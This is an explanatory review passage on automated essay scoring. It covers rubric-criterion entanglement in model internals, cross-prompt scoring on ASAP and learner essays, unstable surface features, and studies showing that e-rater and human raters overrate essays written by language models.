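In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested whether a rubric that lists grammar, vocabulary and cohesion separately limits how far one surface feature can affect the other scores. They had 25 small open-weight models score answers from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. A larger language model rewrote 26 good answers to make them weak on one criterion at a time, and two trained raters checked the rewrites.

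For each criterion, the researchers averaged the numbers a model uses internally to represent the original answers, and subtracted the same average for the weakened answers. The difference is a "direction" from, say, weak grammar to good grammar. They then shifted a model's internal numbers along one of these directions while it scored a weakened answer.

If a model judged grammar separately, the grammar direction should raise the score of an answer with weakened grammar much more than the vocabulary direction does. The matching direction's advantage was only about 2% of the total effect, and the researchers did not detect it in any of the ten comparisons they could test reliably. The same was true of the seven models that agreed best with human raters. In the two longer tasks, the models represented the criteria in partly different ways, but those differences had little influence on the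 score.

Huang and colleagues suggest that this may mirror the halo effect in human ratings. In such a model, better vocabulary could raise the score much as better cohesion would, even though the rubric lists them separately. The models had at most about 10 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, and each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of answers. Larger models that have learned to follow a rubric may distinguish the criteria more clearly.

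## New essay questions and AI-written essays

A scoring system can become less accurate even if nobody tries to fool it. A testing program may introduce a new essay question, or students may hand in essays that a language model wrote. Either change can weaken the link between a feature and the quality it stands for.

### Scoring a question the model has not met

Testing programs often need scores for a new question before humans have scored enough essays to train a model on it. To measure how well a model scores essays on a question it wasn't trained on, researchers train it on seven of the eight ASAP questions and test it on the eighth, then repeat this with each of the other questions held out. They call this cross-prompt scoring, since "prompt" is their term for an essay question.

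Raw counts can produce wrong scores on a new essay question even if they rank its essays well. The ASAP letters about computers contain about 18 conjunctions on average, and the stories about patience about nine. If the standard deviation in the letters is also nine and the count correlates 0.5 with the score, a model that learned only this from the letters would score an average story half a standard deviation below average because the stories are shorter. Comparing each essay's count with those of other essays on the same question avoids this error and requires no human scores.

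Li and Ng measured how much worse scoring gets on new questions, both on ASAP and on their own collection of learner essays on ten questions. They used one neural scorer when the training essays included answers to the test question, and another, PMAES, when they did not. PMAES combines a learned representation of the text with counted features.

| Training | ASAP (kappa) | Learner essays (kappa) |
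|---|---|---|
| Includes the test question | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Other questions only | 0.60 | 0.25 |

On ASAP, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.77 to 0.68, a smaller drop than in kappa. Part of the drop in kappa therefore came from scores that were too high or too low overall, or too spread out or too close together, rather than from ranking the essays badly. The drop also varied by question. For the letters about computers, kappa was 0.79 when the training data included such letters and 0.78 when it didn't.

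*Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits* (Li and Ng, 2026) examines training that also uses the unscored essays on the new question. A school has those essays as soon as its pupils hand them in.

### What transfers and what does not

PMAES also predicted separate scores for the traits of the learner essays. For each trait, the table shows how closely it relates to overall quality, according to the annotators, and how well the model predicted it on a new question.

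| Trait | Correlation with overall quality | Model's agreement on a new question (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Development | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Organisation | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Technical quality | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Sentence structure | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Cohesion | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.52 | 0.13 |
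| Clarity of the thesis | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The model did best on sentence structure and cohesion, which a program can partly measure by counting. It did worst on clarity of the thesis and on persuasiveness, the trait that correlates most closely with the overall score. The new question was only part of the difficulty, because no model's kappa for persuasiveness exceeded 0.20 even when the training set included essays on the test question.

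The way annotators combine trait scores into an overall score transfers much better to new questions. Li and Ng fitted a model that received only the human trait scores, and its kappa for overall quality on new questions was 0.87. This figure is probably higher because the same annotators gave both the trait scores and the overall score, but it suggests that the main obstacle is measuring the traits rather than weighting them.

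The counted features themselves behave very differently in the two collections.

| Feature | Correlation with score, ASAP | Correlation with score, learner essays |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Sentences | 0.65 | −0.11 |
| Words | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Spelling errors | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Coleman–Liau readability | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | −0.02 | 0.25 |

A model that learned from ASAP to give higher scores for more spelling errors would rank the learner essays backwards on that feature. The spelling-error count also includes some rare but correct words, because it counts words missing from a reference collection of English. A feature labelled "conjunction", probably the total number of conjunctions, drops from 0.45 to −0.08, although the second figure may belong to another feature with the same label.

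Within ASAP, however, length is a stable cue. On all eight questions, measures that grow with length are among the five best predictors, with correlations from about 0.6 to 0.8. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, the rule that scored ASAP essays by length alone reached 0.52 without any training, not far below the 0.60 of PMAES.

### Can a cue that transfers be a shortcut?

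Length still predicts scores in ASAP when the question changes, so it does not look like a shortcut there, if a shortcut is a cue that fails on new essays. But all eight ASAP questions come from school tests in which longer essays score higher. Among Li and Ng's learner essays, which vary little in length, the number of words is nearly useless for predicting scores. Testing a model on a new question shows whether a cue still works when the topic changes, but not whether it depends on a condition that the old and new questions share, such as a time limit.

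Testing a scoring model on a new essay question can favour features that ignore what the essay says. The word "research" may be a sign of a strong letter about computers but mean nothing in a story about patience. A model that learned to look for relevant vocabulary will therefore lose accuracy on a new question, while one that counts words may not, even though raters are supposed to reward relevance. Some features, such as the error rate in an examination of written English, apply to any topic and also measure part of what the exam is meant to assess.

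*Task-Independent Features for Automated Essay Grading* used English and German essays to examine which features depend on the task. Models transferred better between tasks when they used only task-independent features, and better still when the tasks were of the same type. Li and Ng therefore call the usual ASAP test "rather strange", because a model may have to score stories after training partly on letters and on responses to a text, and raters judge these types of writing by different rubrics.

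Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* that for new questions, simpler, traditional models with carefully engineered features were more promising than complex neural networks, for both accuracy and fairness. Models trained on essays answering the same question were usually more accurate, but more often biased between students of different economic status. One likely reason the networks did worse on new questions is that a network with millions of weights can learn the vocabulary of seven topics in detail, and most of that doesn't help it score essays on an eighth.

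More recent work suggests that this problem comes from training on a few questions rather than from learned representations in general. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the numbers large language models compute internally while reading an essay distinguish good essays from weak ones well across questions. Other researchers try to remove the topic from what a network learns. The method in *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) outperformed nine earlier ones on the ASAP++ trait scores, particularly for traits that depend on the topic. In *TRATES* (2025), a language model answers questions based on the rubric, and a simple regression uses the answers together with general measures of writing quality.

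Gains also depend on the essay collection. In *MAPLE*, Albatarni, Bashendy and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to adapt to new questions. This raised kappa by 0.085 on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, but by only 0.03 on LAILA, a collection of Arabic essays.

Some high agreement figures for large language models come from tests on questions the models saw in training. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* cites a 2025 study in which two GPT-based models reached a kappa of 0.81 on TOEFL essays. The training and test essays answered the same eight questions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would score essays on a new question. The paper's own model was trained on essays answering two questions outside that set.

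### When a feature stops varying

AI-written essays may answer a familiar question and still differ from the training essays in their surface features. Suppose four pupils make 6, 4, 2 and 0 errors per 100 words, and raters give them 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. The rule

predicted score = 5 − 0.5 × errors per 100 words

reproduces all four scores. Now suppose a language model writes four essays without any errors, and raters give these 2, 3, 4 and 5 points too, because some are better argued than others. The rule gives every one of them a 5. It can't rank the essays, so its kappa is zero, and it overrates them by 1.5 points on average. The two faults are separate. Subtracting 1.5 points would correct the average, but the best and worst essays would still get the same score.

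In practice a feature may only vary less. Let *r* be its correlation with the score in pupils' essays, and *u* its standard deviation in the new essays divided by that in the pupils' essays. If the feature's weight and the rest of the variation in scores stay the same, then

new correlation = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.6, the correlation falls to 0.33, and the variance explained falls from 25% to 11%. With u = 0.1, the variance explained is only 0.3%. Length predicts so little in Li and Ng's collection partly because most of the essays are about equally long. The same would apply to transition phrases if a language model put about the same number in every essay.

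### GRE essays by ten language models

Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, asked ten language models to answer two GRE questions in about 500 words. Each model wrote 100 essays per question. Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that any were written by a machine, and e-rater scored them too. The table shows the averages for five of the models.

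| Model | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1, 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave all ten models' essays higher average scores than human raters did, but it ranked the models in almost the same order, with only GPT-4o and Gemini swapped. It distinguished much less between essays by the same model. For example, it gave 98% of GPT-4's essays a 5, while the human raters gave about half of them a 4 and most of the others a 5.

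Zhong and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the essays' almost faultless language and shallow content. Their measurements only partly support this. All ten models made fewer errors than human test-takers in mechanics (such as punctuation and capitalisation) and in usage. They did about as well as humans on grammar, but eight did worse on style, which includes repeating words. GPT-4o's words averaged 5.9 letters, compared with 5.1 in the human essays.

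Length is probably not the reason. E-rater's organisation and development features together reflect an essay's length, and their published averages imply that a typical GPT-4o essay had about 520 words and a human one about 600. GPT-4o divided its text into about 12 units, compared with about 8 in the human essays, which would raise its organisation score. Its organisation scores also varied about 0.6 times as much as those of the human essays, which is the value of *u* in the example above.

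Raters gave 78% of the first Llama model's essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave about the same share a 4 or more. These essays had few errors in mechanics and usage, but they also had shorter words and fewer units than the human ones, so polished academic prose can't explain e-rater's high scores. The paper doesn't report how e-rater weighted the features, or whether its flags would have sent such essays to a human.

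Classifiers using the same seven features that produced the high scores separated each model's essays from human ones with 95% to 99.5% accuracy. ETS's earlier detector had similarly separated BABEL's nonsense from human essays. These results apply to text that nobody has revised.

Writing for ETS in *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026) argues that such results do not mean e-rater is flawed, because it learned from human essays, in which good language usually accompanies good reasoning. That explanation is fair, but it also implies that the features stood in for reasoning without measuring it. Hao expects the problem mainly in unsupervised assignments, where students can use AI tools, and wants future systems to put more weight on evidence and reasoning. Detecting AI text would not be enough where a teacher allows such tools. If a student has a language model correct an essay, it may remove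 the errors that used to accompany a weak argument without improving the argument.

The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024. Stronger models may argue better. If they do, raters' scores would move closer to e-rater's, and the overrating would shrink without any change to the scoring system.

Scoring systems differ in whether they favour AI text. *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023) found that transformer scorers gave GPT-written text scores 10–15% higher than human text, while feature-based models and older neural networks scored human text considerably higher. The paper suggests that transformers respond to words typical of GPT text because their pretraining included similar text. A model that relies on length would also underrate AI essays that are shorter than the pupils'. The AI essays may have been better, so a higher average is not in itself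 an error, and this is why Zhong and colleagues' human ratings are so useful.

The result also depends on the language model's instructions. According to *Augmenting AI scoring of essays with GPT-generated responses* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-4o can produce essays with surface features similar to students' with the right instructions. Scoring models trained with such essays performed about as well as models trained on student essays, although this varied with the question and training sample size.

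### A Korean rubric with a ceiling

Human raters can also reward AI essays for features that hardly vary. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed ratings of 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by students and 24 by four language models told to write at elementary, middle or high-school level. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points.

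The AI essays averaged 71.8 points and the student essays 53.4, a gap of 18.35. Spelling norms contributed 4.72 points to the gap, more than any other criterion, and a suitably formal register contributed 3.47. Together, the two made up 44.7% of the gap. The AI essays received the maximum score in 70 of 72 ratings for register and in all 72 for spelling, so the spelling ratings did not distinguish the AI essays from one another.

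Students had the highest average scores for creative content (4.4 points, compared with 0.6 to 2.8 for the four models) and for natural Korean phrasing. But the readers agreed poorly on both. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of their average was 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for phrasing, compared with 0.82 for the total score.

The rubric's emphasis on expression does not explain the AI essays' lead. Expression gets half of the rubric's points, compared with 10 out of 45 in the national framework the rubric draws on. But the AI essays led by 17% of the available points for expression, 15% for content and 36% for organisation. If expression had the same share as in the national framework, and the balance between content and organisation stayed the same, the AI essays would still lead by about 19 points.

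The readers may have been influenced by their beliefs about whether a student or an AI wrote each essay. They had helped design the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from AI, and they recorded a guess about each essay's source as they scored it. The student sample also had only two essays per school level. The gap between AI and student scores was 24.75 points at elementary level and 8.63 at high-school level, mainly because the older students' essays scored much higher. Some of the overall gap may therefore exist because the models wrote too well for the age group they were supposed to imitate.
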